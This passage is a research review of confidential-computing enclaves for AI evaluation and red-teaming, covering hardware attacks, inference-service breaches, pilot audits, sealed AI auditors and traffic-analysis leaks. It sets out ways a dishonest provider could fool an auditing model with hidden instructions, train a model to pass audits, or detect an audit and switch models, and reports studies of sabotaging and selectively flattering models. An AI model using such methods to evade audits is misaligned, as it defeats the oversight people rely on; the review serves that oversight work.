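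A neutral data centre is better for both sides. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave's guarantees fail only if the operator and the chip maker collude. The TEE.fail attack means a dishonest operator may not need the chip maker's help, so the two sides need an operator that neither can influence. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that the hardware is in a secure location, or accepting reports only from a list of known processors. An auditor could inspect the machine, record its processor's identity and have the operator keep the machine in a locked cage with cameras.

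France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, takes a similar view. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) concludes that the technology cannot by itself secure an entire system and cannot withstand targeted attacks by a hostile administrator. It advises users facing that threat to avoid shared machines run by a company they can't trust, and to use enclaves on dedicated hardware as extra protection. ANSSI published the paper 11 days before AMD and Intel responded to TEE.fail.

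An enclave makes cheating harder even on the provider's own machine, because someone would have to attack the machine deliberately to get the prompts. Without an enclave, prompts can accidentally end up in a log and then in training data. An enclave therefore helps protect a benchmark from accidental training, but it does much less to reassure a public that already suspects the provider of cheating.

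### Failures in the surrounding software

Recent break-ins at private-inference companies didn't require any attack on the hardware. Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) describes several weak points that came to light in November 2026. At Phala, where Yin and Wang work, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attackers also got through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave.

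At NEAR AI, the flaw was inside the enclave. The company ran language models with SGLang, an open-source program whose function for updating a model's weights can also execute code. NEAR AI had never set a password for it. A second bug, in the company's own software, let outsiders reach SGLang's administrative functions, and an attacker ran malicious code there between 6 and 8 November. Attestation couldn't prevent this, because the vulnerable software was the software the company had approved.

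In the third case, at Venice, the user's software sent the key for encrypting the reply in an unencrypted part of the message. An insider at Venice could have replaced it with another key and read the model's answers. An audit program should put this key inside the encrypted prompt.

Outside reviewers had looked at much of this software. The company teemoon had reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July and noticed the missing password in August, but overlooked both flaws the attacker combined. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, missed the problem at Venice. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services. Publishing the source code and attesting to it therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its flaws in time.

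An audit needs less software than a commercial service. It has one user and no resellers, and it doesn't need a dashboard or a way to update the weights, so a level 3 chat program is small enough for both sides to review thoroughly. Level 4 adds a risk because it lets an outsider run new code. The two sides could keep that code away from the weights by using two enclaves. The first would run the model and record its activations, and the second would receive only the recordings and run the auditor's code on them. A flaw in the second enclave could expose activations but not the weights themselves. The auditor could test new detectors this way, but couldn't do experiments that change the model's activity while it runs.

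## What have the published pilots done?

No published pilot has let an auditor choose a prompt after reading a hidden model's last reply. Between 2024 and 2026, five projects tested AI models in enclaves or released designs for doing so, and none reports going beyond a fixed test (level 1). But some built most of what an adaptive session would need.

### A rehearsal without secrets

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran the earliest of these pilots in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. According to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the pilot was meant to test whether two organisations could agree on a computation when each was hiding part of it from the other. It used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio,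 a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests.

The enclave ran on an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud. Each organisation first shared a mock version of its model or questions, with the right format but invented contents. A researcher used the mock versions to write the test code, then submitted it with rules for its inputs, outputs and execution. Both organisations read and approved all the code before sending the real model and questions to the enclave. Only the researcher who had started the test received the result, and the enclave then shut down and deleted everything it still held.

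The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. People spent nearly 27 minutes of this writing and approving the code. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the result took the other 1 minute and 11 seconds. The total excludes the time each organisation needed to authorise the pilot, which Trask and colleagues list as something to assess but give no figure for. They also didn't measure how much the enclave slowed the model down, and cite an outside figure of less than 5%.

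The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which a provider would often want to hide. Participants also found the process too technically detailed, and asked for something as simple as the lock icon browsers show for a secure website.

### Tests on ordinary processors

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a system for a provider and an auditor who don't trust each other. The team, all at the University of Cambridge, tested it without an outside provider or auditor. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, covering exam questions, summaries and toxic chat messages. Each audit runs in an enclave and releases a single overall result. The enclave signs a statement linking this result to the exact model, test code and prompts, and the design calls for publishing the statement in a public log.

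The prototype ran in Amazon's Nitro enclaves, on ordinary processors without a GPU. The model produced 1.84 tokens per second in the enclave and 2.04 on the same number of processor cores without one, so the protection made it about 10% slower. But the enclave needed a larger machine, which doubled the hourly price, and a GPU without protection produced 202 tokens per second. Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure is for an unprotected processor. At the prices they report, the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU.

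Even at this speed, the model could write a 50-token reply in about 27 seconds, which is fast enough for a person who reads each reply before writing the next prompt. The main obstacle to adaptive testing was the rule that only one overall result could leave the enclave.

A later step in the same protocol comes closer to level 3. After the audit, members of the public can chat with the model in an enclave and receive a signed statement that links their prompt and the reply to the audited model. An auditor could presumably red-team the model this way, but Schnabl and colleagues report measurements only for the benchmarks.

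Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each to fit it into the enclave's memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the exam questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the version on the GPU, although the two also differed in how much text they could take in. Their rates of toxic output were similar, at 2.4% and 2.6%. The protocol can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, and the researchers suggest that an audit of the compressed version is then a valid approximation. This may be reasonable for average scores, but red-teamers look for rare failures, and compression could remove some of those or add new ones. An auditor would therefore have to repeat any important finding on the original.

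Amazon both runs the machines and makes the protection, so it could break that protection without colluding with another company. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the audit on several makers' enclaves so that readers can choose which result to trust. But each enclave would then contain the model and the prompts, so an attacker would only have to break one to get them.

TikTok's ManaTEE, started in 2024 and since made open source, is a tool for a similar kind of test. In *ManaTEE*, Sun and Choi write that the provider loads its model into an Intel or AMD enclave and both sides agree on a test script. The enclave runs the script and signs the results together with fingerprints of the model and the script. Sun and Choi explain how to use ManaTEE with lm-evaluation-harness, a popular program for running standard benchmarks, but they name no outside auditor or model and report no measured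 overhead, so ManaTEE is better counted as a published tool than as a pilot.

ManaTEE mainly protects the provider, because both sides know the script and the standard benchmarks are public. Sun and Choi write that even a malicious script cannot extract the model, but isolation alone would not stop a script from hiding weights in its results. The two sides could agree on a script that searches for failures by itself, which would be level 2, but Sun and Choi don't describe one.

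### The double-blind test of Gemini

In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind and outside evaluators used an enclave to keep real secrets from each other. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the results. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest of its generation, which Google had been selling for about a year.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that two organisations tested the model in turn. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which develops methods for auditing AI companies, went first. It used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute followed with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's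 context.

AVERI's prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers who wrote them had signed non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons had not shared the prompts widely, even with the working groups that defined the hazards. Trask and colleagues don't report how many prompts AVERI used.

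The enclave ran on one H100 GPU and an Intel processor in Google's cloud. Google streamed the weights into the enclave and ran the model with its own serving software. OpenMined's program PySyft managed the exchange and ran code only after both sides had approved it.

In the general design, the evaluator receives only overall scores. In AVERI's test, however, AVERI decrypted the model's full outputs and its staff graded them, while Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies. An auditor at level 3 needs this kind of access, although AVERI used it only to grade replies to a fixed set of prompts.

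MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises AVERI's pilot report, by Carly Tryens. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, but neither organisation published a safety score for the model. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, said it took no payment for the work. AVERI accepts API credits from Google DeepMind and several other AI companies.

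Trask and colleagues report a slowdown of less than 5%, but they took this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and did not measure it in the pilot. Other measurements make it plausible for a large batch of prompts. Zhu, Yin and colleagues found an overhead of less than 7% for typical use on H100-generation GPUs in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss of a few percent on the newer B200 when they configured the software correctly. An auditor working alone might see a larger slowdown, as Schambach and colleagues did with single conversations.

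### How much did AVERI still have to trust Google?

Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the enclave's operating system. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI had to rely on the company in several ways.

The syft-restrict tool could not check all of Google's code, because some of Gemini's operations were proprietary. AVERI's prompts were therefore handled by hidden Google code that had not been fully checked for ways it could leak them.

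Nobody outside Google could rebuild the operating system exactly either, because each build includes private signing keys. The source code is public, and an outside party has validated the build process. AVERI could compare the enclave's fingerprint with the one Google had published, but it couldn't compute the fingerprint from the source code.

AVERI also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report. Trask and colleagues recommend a design in which each side checks the hardware maker's signature itself. The 2024 rehearsal did better in one respect, because the companies that ran the attestation services, Microsoft and NVIDIA, were neither the provider nor the auditor.

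Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but this is true only if Google's own code and services worked as described. An auditor who doubted this could ask for a different company's cloud and an independent attestation service. Trask and colleagues plan to revisit the security weaknesses and the proprietary code in future work.

They also suggest that attestation could help with testing models that have strong hacking skills. They speculate that if such a model changed its weights or its sandbox, the enclave's fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. This doesn't follow from how they describe attestation elsewhere in the paper. The enclave fingerprints the software as it loads, so it would not detect a later change unless something kept checking the software while it ran.

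### Looking inside a much larger model

An H100's 80 gigabytes of memory is too little for the largest models, and Trask and colleagues name clusters of many protected GPUs as their next step. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has already run a test on a much larger model and also examined the model's internal activity. But the model was GLM-5.1, which is open, so there were no secret weights to protect.

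Pour Demain had been working on the design since at least March 2025, when Tlaie and Farrell published an early version. The 2026 conference paper *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* adds two main parts to an enclave. The first is a standard interface through which auditors request measurements of the model's internal activity without receiving the raw parameters. The second controls what leaves the enclave and limits how much anyone could extract. The paper describes three ways to set this up, which differ in whom each side has to trust. It presents the enclave technology as ready for production, but the measuring interface as a design that still has to be built and tested.

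*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* reports the test. It was written by McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), who work for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclaves. GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, ran on eight H200 GPUs. Pour Demain used vllm-lens, a program from the UK AI Security Institute that copies a model's activations as each layer runs. The full design would also let auditors alter the model's internal activity, trace which of its "experts" handle a prompt, and measure how small changes in the input affect the model.

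The enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% without vllm-lens and by 33.4% with it. The slowdown is larger with vllm-lens because the processor has to send every command to the GPU separately, which is especially slow in an enclave, as Asad and Grunseid's simulation also showed. Generating one token takes hundreds of commands. The software normally records the whole sequence once and replays it for each token with a single command. But vllm-lens copies activations with ordinary Python code, which doesn't run during a replay, so it has to switch the recording off.

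McCann-Sayles and Verma confirmed this explanation by switching the recording off without using vllm-lens. The times below appear to come from a second model, which they don't name.

| Software | Without an enclave | In an enclave | Slowdown from the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with recording | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds | 11.1% |
| Recording off | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds | 33.1% |
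| Recording off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds | 38.3% |

Copying the activations therefore made little difference, and switching off the recording caused most of the extra slowdown. The percentages understate the slowdown an auditor would notice, because each compares the same software with and without an enclave. Running vllm-lens inside an enclave took almost five times as long as running the normal software without one. Most of that delay would occur on an unprotected machine too, where vllm-lens took about three and a half times as long as the normal software. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching the recording off only for the layers the auditor wants to measure, but have not yet tried it.

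The figures come from a vendor, but there are few others to compare them with. Tinfoil (2026) looked for earlier public measurements on GPUs of this generation and found only one paper that covered several GPUs at once, which used emulated drivers.

Pour Demain also demonstrated its controls on access and export, according to McCann-Sayles and Verma. They describe an auditor who brings a dataset and the code to run it, which is level 1 with internal measurements. In principle, an auditor could choose each measurement after seeing the result of the previous one, as long as the interface offered it. They don't say what question the audit tried to answer, which prompts it used or what left the enclave.

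### Why did the pilots stop at level 1?

The pilots aimed to keep test prompts from leaking, which largely explains why they used fixed sets. Isaac and colleagues compare the problem to a student who has seen the exam questions in advance. Trask and colleagues read a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues as finding strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it tested. A fixed set of prompts is valuable because evaluators want to reuse it, so it was a natural place to start. This kind of leak does less harm when an auditor invents prompts during a session.

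The pilots' procedures also suit a single run. In the OpenMined projects, both sides approve the code, the enclave runs it and releases the result, and then the enclave shuts down. For an adaptive session, the enclave would have to keep running and store the conversation.

An auditor could adapt between runs without changing this procedure. The medication search would need three runs, one each for wording, language and length. If each took 28 minutes, as in the 2024 rehearsal, the search would take less than an hour and a half. But at that rate, sending 37 prompts one at a time, as participants at DEF CON did in 50 minutes, would take about 17 hours. A real provider would probably take longer to approve each run, since the people in the rehearsal had no secrets to protect. Legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck for Gemini, but Trask and colleagues don't say how long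 these steps took.

Approving a chat program once would avoid most of these delays. In the Gemini test, the enclave ran Google's serving software, and AVERI could read replies that Google could not. They would also have needed a program that stayed open and accepted more encrypted prompts, as private inference services already do.

The table compares what each project ran with what its design could support after modest changes.

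| Project | Parties | Model and prompts | Hardware | What left the enclave | Overhead | Level run | Level within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined rehearsal, 2024 | OpenMined, Anthropic, UK AI Safety Institute | GPT-2; five rows of a public dataset | H100 GPU, AMD processor | The result, for one researcher | Not measured | 1 | 2, with an approved search program |
| Attestable Audits, 2025 | University of Cambridge researchers | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed; 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Amazon enclave without a GPU | One overall result per audit | About 10% slower than the same processor cores without an enclave | 1 | 3, through its public chat step |
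| ManaTEE | TikTok; no auditor named | No model named; standard benchmarks | Intel or AMD enclave | Signed results | Not reported | No audit reported | 2, with an agreed search script |
| Double-blind test, 2026 | Google DeepMind, AVERI, MLCommons, OpenMined, Singapore AI Safety Institute | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite; private prompts | One H100 GPU, Intel processor | In AVERI's test, full replies for AVERI only | Not measured; "less than 5%" comes from NVIDIA | 1 | 3, with a program that accepts further prompts |
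| Pour Demain test, 2026 | Pour Demain, Tinfoil | GLM-5.1; prompts not described | Eight H200 GPUs | Not described | 33.4% with vllm-lens, 6.7% without | 1, as far as described | 3, with agreed internal measurements |

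## Can an AI auditor inside the enclave do the adapting?

The two sides could seal a second AI model in the enclave to red-team the provider's hidden model (the target), instead of having a person read the target's replies. They would first agree on the auditing model, its instructions and the form of its report. The auditing model would then question the target, read each reply and choose the next prompt, for as many rounds as both sides allow. Only the agreed report would leave the enclave, and the enclave would delete everything else.

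In the medication example, the instructions might be to look for unsafe advice in any language. If the auditing model found that the French answers mixed up two brand names, it could investigate further without asking anyone. The auditor would then receive a count of each kind of unsafe answer.

An AI auditor inside the enclave counts as level 2, because an approved program does the searching, but a language model can pursue a lead much as a level 3 auditor would. It could also write new measuring code, as at level 4. The provider would have less reason to review that code, since its results would go only to the auditing model. So far, though, researchers have only used sealed models to read documents, code and logs, not to question another model.

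### A model as the trusted third party

The idea comes from *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a capable model could act as the trusted third party that cryptographers try to replace with a protocol. The paper calls this a Trusted Capable Model Environment. For example, two millionaires could find out who is richer without telling each other their wealth. They would agree on a model, a prompt to pick the larger of two numbers, and a rule that the model may output only "first" or "second".

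Cryptography already handles such a simple comparison well. A model is more useful for questions that nobody can write as a formula. In another of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data carelessly. The model reads the company's code and database and can output only yes or no.

Shumailov and colleagues require that the model keep nothing from one use to the next, that both sides be able to verify what goes in and out, and that the model be trustworthy and good enough at the task. A red-teaming model would have to remember earlier conversations, so the enclave would erase its memory at the end of the campaign rather than after each question.

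They acknowledge that these guarantees are weaker than cryptographic ones, because they depend on how well a model behaves. When they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether colourings of small random networks gave connected points different colours, it was right only 35% of the time. That model is now old, but it still makes sense for an auditing model to leave exact steps, such as counting failures, to ordinary programs. The test suggested this remedy because the model was better at writing code for the check than at doing the check.

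*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype that adapts its questions. One AI agent works for the outside party and asks about a private codebase. A second agent, meant to run in an enclave, searches the code and answers only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The first agent uses each answer to choose its next question. With four possible answers, each reply reveals at most two bits, so 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits.

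Rowstron tried this on the code behind 21 computer science papers. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes and 23 to 54 questions. When Rowstron gave the first agent the wrong paper, it correctly concluded every time that the code didn't match. But it also answered three questions about each codebase alone, such as whether the code was of production quality. Of those 63 answers, 18 changed with the paper, so a sealed auditor needs precise questions.

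The prototype didn't protect the code, because Rowstron only emulated the enclave and the second agent sent what it read to an outside Gemini model. Small open models could have run inside an enclave, but Rowstron judged them much less capable.

*Auditor in a box*, a 2026 proposal, separates technical problems from process problems. The technical problems, such as securing a machine against a particular opponent, depend on the setting. The process problems are agreeing on what the box should do and what happens when it is wrong, and they arise however much the two sides trust each other. Both sides sign a plan that lists the inputs, every step and the outputs. According to the companion paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, any change of scope needs new signatures from both. For red-teaming, they would have to sign a plan that lets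 the AI auditor write its own prompts.

The prototype runs an open model in one of Tinfoil's enclaves. In its example, an AI company may ask only what share of a user's chats are about work, and the company receives only the totals. The demonstration isn't secure yet because anyone can sign in as either side. No real opponent has tried to break it.

### The first measurements

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built the most complete version so far and measured how well it keeps secrets. They used an Intel processor and an H100 GPU, both in confidential mode, and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had three tasks:

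- answering questions about a private document
- finding the categories that several private collections have in common
- answering questions from a private database

Each task had secrets that the answers must not reveal, mainly names, places and dates. Duddu and He trained each model to withhold these secrets even when someone deliberately disturbed its internal activity. A second model, Qwen3-8B, then checked every answer and, if it found a leak, rewrote the answer without the secret.

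The table compares each model with and without these defences. The accuracy score runs from 0 to 1 and measures overlap with the correct answer. Leakage is the share of answers that revealed a secret, directly or indirectly, in response to prompts designed to extract it.

| Task | Model | Accuracy without defences | Accuracy with defences | Leakage without defences | Leakage with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
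| Document | Ministral-8B | 0.64 | 0.62 | 100% | 3% |
| Document | Gemma-2-9B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 100% | 1% |
| Document | OLMo-2-7B | 0.73 | 0.71 | 59% | 2% |
| Collections | Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 100% | 2% |
| Collections | Gemma-2-9B | 0.78 | 0.64 | 99% | 4% |
| Collections | OLMo-2-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 49% | 3% |
| Database | Ministral-8B | 0.64 | 0.62 | 100% | 3% |
| Database | Gemma-2-9B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 99% | 3% |
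| Database | OLMo-2-7B | 0.69 | 0.67 | 80% | 0% |

An enclave alone therefore did little to stop a model from leaking secrets in its answers. The defences stopped most leaks with little loss of accuracy, except when Gemma compared collections. But they were slow. Answering a question about a document took 2 to 3 seconds, the monitor added 8.6 seconds, and rewriting added another 29.4 seconds. A sealed red-teamer could avoid most of this delay, because only its final report needs checking.

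The true leakage may be higher than the table shows. A program picked out the secrets, and Duddu and He point out that leaks of any secret it missed were not counted. They also used Qwen3-8B both as the monitor and as the judge of indirect leaks, so the judge could easily have missed the same leaks as the monitor. In a separate check, the monitor caught between 75% and 98% of leaks, depending on the task and model.

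Duddu and He did not test red-teaming. Their models answered questions about fixed texts, and nobody had trained those texts to mislead them.

### Can the target fool the auditing model?

The auditing model reads every reply from the target, so a reply could contain hidden instructions to report no failures. A dishonest provider could train the target to write such replies. If the auditing model is open, the provider can test them on its own copy until they work.

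*Auditor in a box* offers two defences. The plan can list several auditing models and have the enclave pick one at random, so that a trick has to work on all of them. Each side can also place its own secret filter in front of the auditing model to detect hidden instructions. The first defence is weak if the list is short, because the provider can practise against every model on it. It would be safer for the auditor to name the auditing model only after the provider has committed to the target's weights.

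Rowstron accepts that hidden instructions may sometimes work and relies on deterrence. The system fingerprints every file before the audit, and both sides sign a running record of what the sealed agent reads, so a company that cheats leaves evidence. Deterrence would be less effective in red-teaming because a target can tailor each reply to the question even if its weights are fixed, whereas a file can't change during the audit. The audited company in Rowstron's design also holds the only key to the full record, so the auditor might need a court order to read it.

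A provider that appears honest could also run the agreed auditing model beforehand and train its own model to pass the audit. Keeping the starting questions secret would make this harder, as it would with any approved search program.

### How much can the report contain?

The main proposed defence against leaks is to keep the output small. *Auditor in a box* suggests as little as one bit per run, a limit that an ordinary program can enforce whatever the AI auditor does. But one bit can only indicate whether the AI auditor found a failure, and with enough attempts it almost certainly will, as CAISI's competition showed.

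A table of counts would be much more informative and still small. For the reference campaign of 10,000 conversations, each count needs 14 bits, so counts for 20 kinds of failure fit into 280 bits. Even if the auditing model used every bit to leak secrets, it could reveal only 35 bytes.

The auditor would probably also want to see the prompts that worked, since it can't confirm or explain a failure from a count alone. But the auditing model wrote those prompts after reading the target's replies, so they could carry secrets too. A page of 3,000 characters can hold about 24,000 bits. Duddu and He's filter could check the page, but only if the provider could list its secrets in advance, which is harder for training techniques than for names.

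### Can both sides rely on its judgement?

Shumailov and colleagues argue that using a model as the third party requires less trust than using a person, because a person could choose to reveal a secret, while a sealed model can reveal only what its permitted output allows. This is a good argument about secrecy, but both sides still have to trust the model's judgement without fully understanding how it reaches its conclusions.

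*Auditor in a box* handles mistakes through appeals. If the model wrongly flags a company, the company can correct the data or propose a second question that would clear it, and the box evaluates the appeal under rules both sides have signed. A public log records rejected appeals, which exposes any company that keeps trying small changes until one works. Appeals should be easier in red-teaming, because the enclave can run the same prompt again and have a different model judge the reply.

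However, nobody appeals when the auditing model misses a failure. The proposal recommends making the auditing model oversensitive, which helps it recognise a bad reply but doesn't help if it never tries the prompt that would produce one. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, one of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The AI investigator missed this in ordinary chat and found it only with a tool that generated messages from many kinds of users.

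### What is lost without a person?

AI red-teamers often find more failures than people do. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained for red-teaming that substantially outperformed human attackers at hijacking AI agents in the same test environments, though it may not be better at other kinds of red-teaming. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites an analysis of 214,271 attacks by 1,674 participants, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. If participants chose their own methods, the more skilled ones may have automated more often, which could explain part of the gap.

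The evidence is weaker for open-ended investigation. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), the three strongest AI models scored between 31.8% and 37.1% at identifying sabotage, compared with 21.9% for people with AI help. The differences were not statistically significant, and even the best model missed most of the sabotage.

A person and an AI can also audit a model together. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, without flagging either of two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour, and a sealed audit would have to run without the person.

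In these proposals, people outside the enclave stay involved. In *Auditor in a box*, a person with access to the company's systems works out which questions are worth asking, turns them into a program for the box, and returns regularly to look for new ones. A red team could similarly split the reference campaign into ten runs of 1,000 conversations. It could then read the counts and change the instructions up to nine times, but it still couldn't notice an odd phrase in a single reply.

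### Would a provider accept unlimited probing?

A provider may not want an outsider's program to question its model indefinitely. Rowstron lets the audited company limit how many questions are asked and how many times the sealed agent can consult the code for each question.

Limiting the length of the report seems better than limiting the number of questions. With an ordinary API, more questions give an outsider more replies to use in copying the model, but here the replies never leave the enclave. If the report is limited to 280 bits, a million conversations can reveal no more to the outside auditor than a thousand. The provider would still have to pay for the computing or agree on who will. An auditing model as large as the target would roughly double the number of GPUs needed.

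### What would an experiment have to show?

The basic test would compare how many different failures a sealed auditing model and a human team with open access each find per thousand conversations. Repeats of the same failure should not count, because a program can find one weakness and exploit it hundreds of times. A third group, in which people read the auditing model's conversations and redirect it, would show how much the sealing itself reduces the number of failures found.

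The experiment would need targets with planted failures, like the 56 models in Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, and some harmless targets to measure false alarms. Human comparison groups are hard to organise. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, and that it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for meaningful statistics.

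A small difference between human testers and the sealed model would take many conversations to detect. Suppose people find five failures per thousand conversations and the sealed model finds four. If failures are independent, each side needs roughly 36,000 conversations before the expected gap is twice its standard error. At the DEF CON pace, that would take people more than 3,800 hours. If the sealed model found only half as many failures as people did, each side would need about 4,800 conversations, which would take people roughly 510 hours.

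The researchers should also train some of the targets to deceive the auditing model, because a sealed auditor that works only on cooperative targets would be of little use against a dishonest provider. To test for leaks, they could give each target a made-up secret and offer a reward to anyone who recovers it from the released report.

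## What do the questions and answers give away?

Encryption hides what the auditor writes, but the provider can still see the timing and length of each message. The auditor also learns something about the model from every reply, whichever cryptographic tool is used. Both leaks are harder to control in an adaptive session, because each message depends on the last reply and the auditor can keep returning to whatever looks interesting.

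### What can the provider learn from encrypted messages?

Ordinary internet encryption adds only a small constant to a message's length, so an observer can tell how long the original was. Chat services stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model writes it. Anyone watching the connection therefore sees a sequence of sizes and delays that reflects the words in the reply. An attack from 2024 used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of AI assistants' replies and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

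In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to detect conversations about a single topic, the legality of money laundering, from packet sizes and timing. They asked 28 models about it in 100 different wordings, mixed these questions with more than 11,000 unrelated ones, and trained classifiers to pick out the target conversations. The classifiers scored above 97% for 17 of the models, where 100% means ranking every target conversation above all the others. They project that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the target conversations without a false alarm, even if other conversations outnumbered them 10,000 to one.

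That projection extrapolates from a much smaller test. Distinguishing questions about money laundering from random questions is also easier than distinguishing one dangerous topic from another, which a provider would have to do during an audit.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to red-teaming, because one of its six kinds of prompt was adversarial requests. The researchers sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten open models. Their classifiers identified the kind of prompt from the traffic of the replies alone 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The classifiers recognised 71% of the adversarial requests, but about a third of the messages they labelled adversarial were something else. There were only ten prompts of each kind, so these figures are rough.

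Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, reconstructed both sides of conversations with medical and legal applications. They used each application as ordinary customers and recorded the traffic from their own conversations. They then intercepted someone else's traffic, looked up the most similar recordings, and had a language model write a conversation that matched the sizes and timing of the intercepted traffic. On average they recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation, even though the applications had some defences.

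A provider would find this attack easier than an outsider would, because it can run its own model on as many practice prompts as it likes, on the same hardware that the audit uses. Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation don't fully solve the problem either. Each token takes at least one exchange of messages, so the provider can count the tokens in every reply.

### Would an adaptive search stand out?

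In the medication example, the auditor tries ten wordings of a question, then ten languages, then five conversation lengths. The provider would see ten short prompts of similar size, then ten whose sizes vary a lot, then five longer conversations. The sizes vary across languages because a Khmer letter takes three bytes in the usual text encoding and an English letter takes one. The provider could guess the order of the search without reading the messages, and a long run of follow-ups to one reply would suggest that the auditor had found something. McDonald and Bar Or didn't test multi-turn conversations, but they expect them to leak more than single questions.

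Search programs also produce recognisable traffic patterns. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task, and identified the task about 85% of the time from the traffic between the agents and their model. With the traffic of only one agent, they were right 66.5% to 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised. *ANT* (2026) provides a dataset for studying the same problem, including whether traffic reveals that an agent is doing something risky.

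Fixed tests are easier to recognise than adaptive ones if the provider has a copy of the prompts. In *OTRO*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a prompt's length reveals to an observer who knows it is one of 20,000. Identifying one prompt out of 20,000 takes 14.29 bits, and the length in bytes supplies 8.75 of them. This leaves the equivalent of about 46 candidates, or about two if the prompt is longer than 500 bytes. A few prompt lengths in the right order would therefore be enough to identify a public benchmark. An adaptive auditor's new prompts are not on any list, so the provider can infer at most their general topic.

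How the provider could use this information depends on the audit. If it set up the enclave, it already knows that an audit is under way. If the auditor poses as an ordinary customer, a provider that recognises the pattern could send the session to a more cautious model, unless attestation or a commitment prevents the switch. In either case, a provider that learned the topic could train its next model on similar questions, prepare a public response or, if the terms allow, withdraw from the audit before the auditor has anything to report.

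### How the active parts of a model reveal the text

The provider may also be able to see which parts of the model are active. Some models divide their parameters into groups called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. The choice depends on the token and its context, so a record of the choices carries information about the text.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that an observer could reconstruct most of a text from a model's expert choices alone. They ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of web text and recorded which 4 of the 32 experts in each of its 24 layers processed each token. A second model trained on these records recovered 91.2% of the tokens in new 32-token passages. A simpler model that decoded each token separately recovered 63.1%.

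The expert choices for a token contain more than enough information to identify it. The model's vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, so identifying one takes at most log<sub>2</sub> 201,088, or about 17.6 bits. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the choices for one token carry up to 206 bits, though many of these bits repeat the same information or describe the context.

They assume the observer already has the record. In secure computation, the provider might get it automatically. Many of the faster protocols let the provider multiply encrypted data by its own unencrypted weights. If it uses only the weights of the chosen experts, it learns which experts those are. Running every expert would hide the choice, but it would lose the savings in computation that experts are meant to bring.

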